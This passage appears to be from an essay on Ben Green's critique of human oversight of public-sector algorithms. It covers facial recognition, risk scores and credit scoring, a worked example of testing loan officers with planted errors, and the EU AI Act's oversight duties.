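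Green argues that oversight rules also shift blame down to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Although the officers could have investigated properly, police leaders had chosen a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces, and blaming the officers drew attention away from that choice.

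Green particularly criticizes the idea that frequent overrides prove oversight is real. Some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. An agency could satisfy such guidance by having its staff reverse more of the software's decisions, even if most of the reversals were mistakes. US judges already depart from risk scores regularly, and Green cites evidence that they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release.

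### Proof before adoption

The usual reply to Green is that bad oversight is a reason to demand better oversight. His own article reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the case of the German mammography alerts, a person and a program also seem to have caught more together. These results don't refute Green's reading of the research as a whole, but they suggest that the details of an arrangement matter too much for a general verdict. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat oversight as something an organisation can design and assess.

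Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. He and his critics can agree on much of this, but they still disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Green would not use the algorithm in that case, which is safer if the existing decisions are sound but harmful if tired or prejudiced officials are making them badly.

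A bank could run such a test on its loan officers fairly cheaply by slipping 100 wrongly refused applications into their normal work. If the officers caught 60, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 69%. The bank would also have to include correct refusals, because officers may reverse those too. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and the officers reverse 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. They would correct 60 errors and make 90 new ones, but a test that included only wrong refusals would show only the 60 corrections.

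The AI Act does not require this. Before using credit-scoring software, the bank will have to assess its effect on people's rights, describe its human oversight and notify a regulator of the results. This duty (Article 27) also starts in December 2027. Describing the oversight does not show that it works, however. Providers of loan and hiring software will check their own compliance, and no outside body will have to approve the product first. The unfinished standards could still set a minimum catch rate or require tests with planted errors. If they require only a trained person and an override button, a bank could comply even if its officers almost never notice a wrong refusal.
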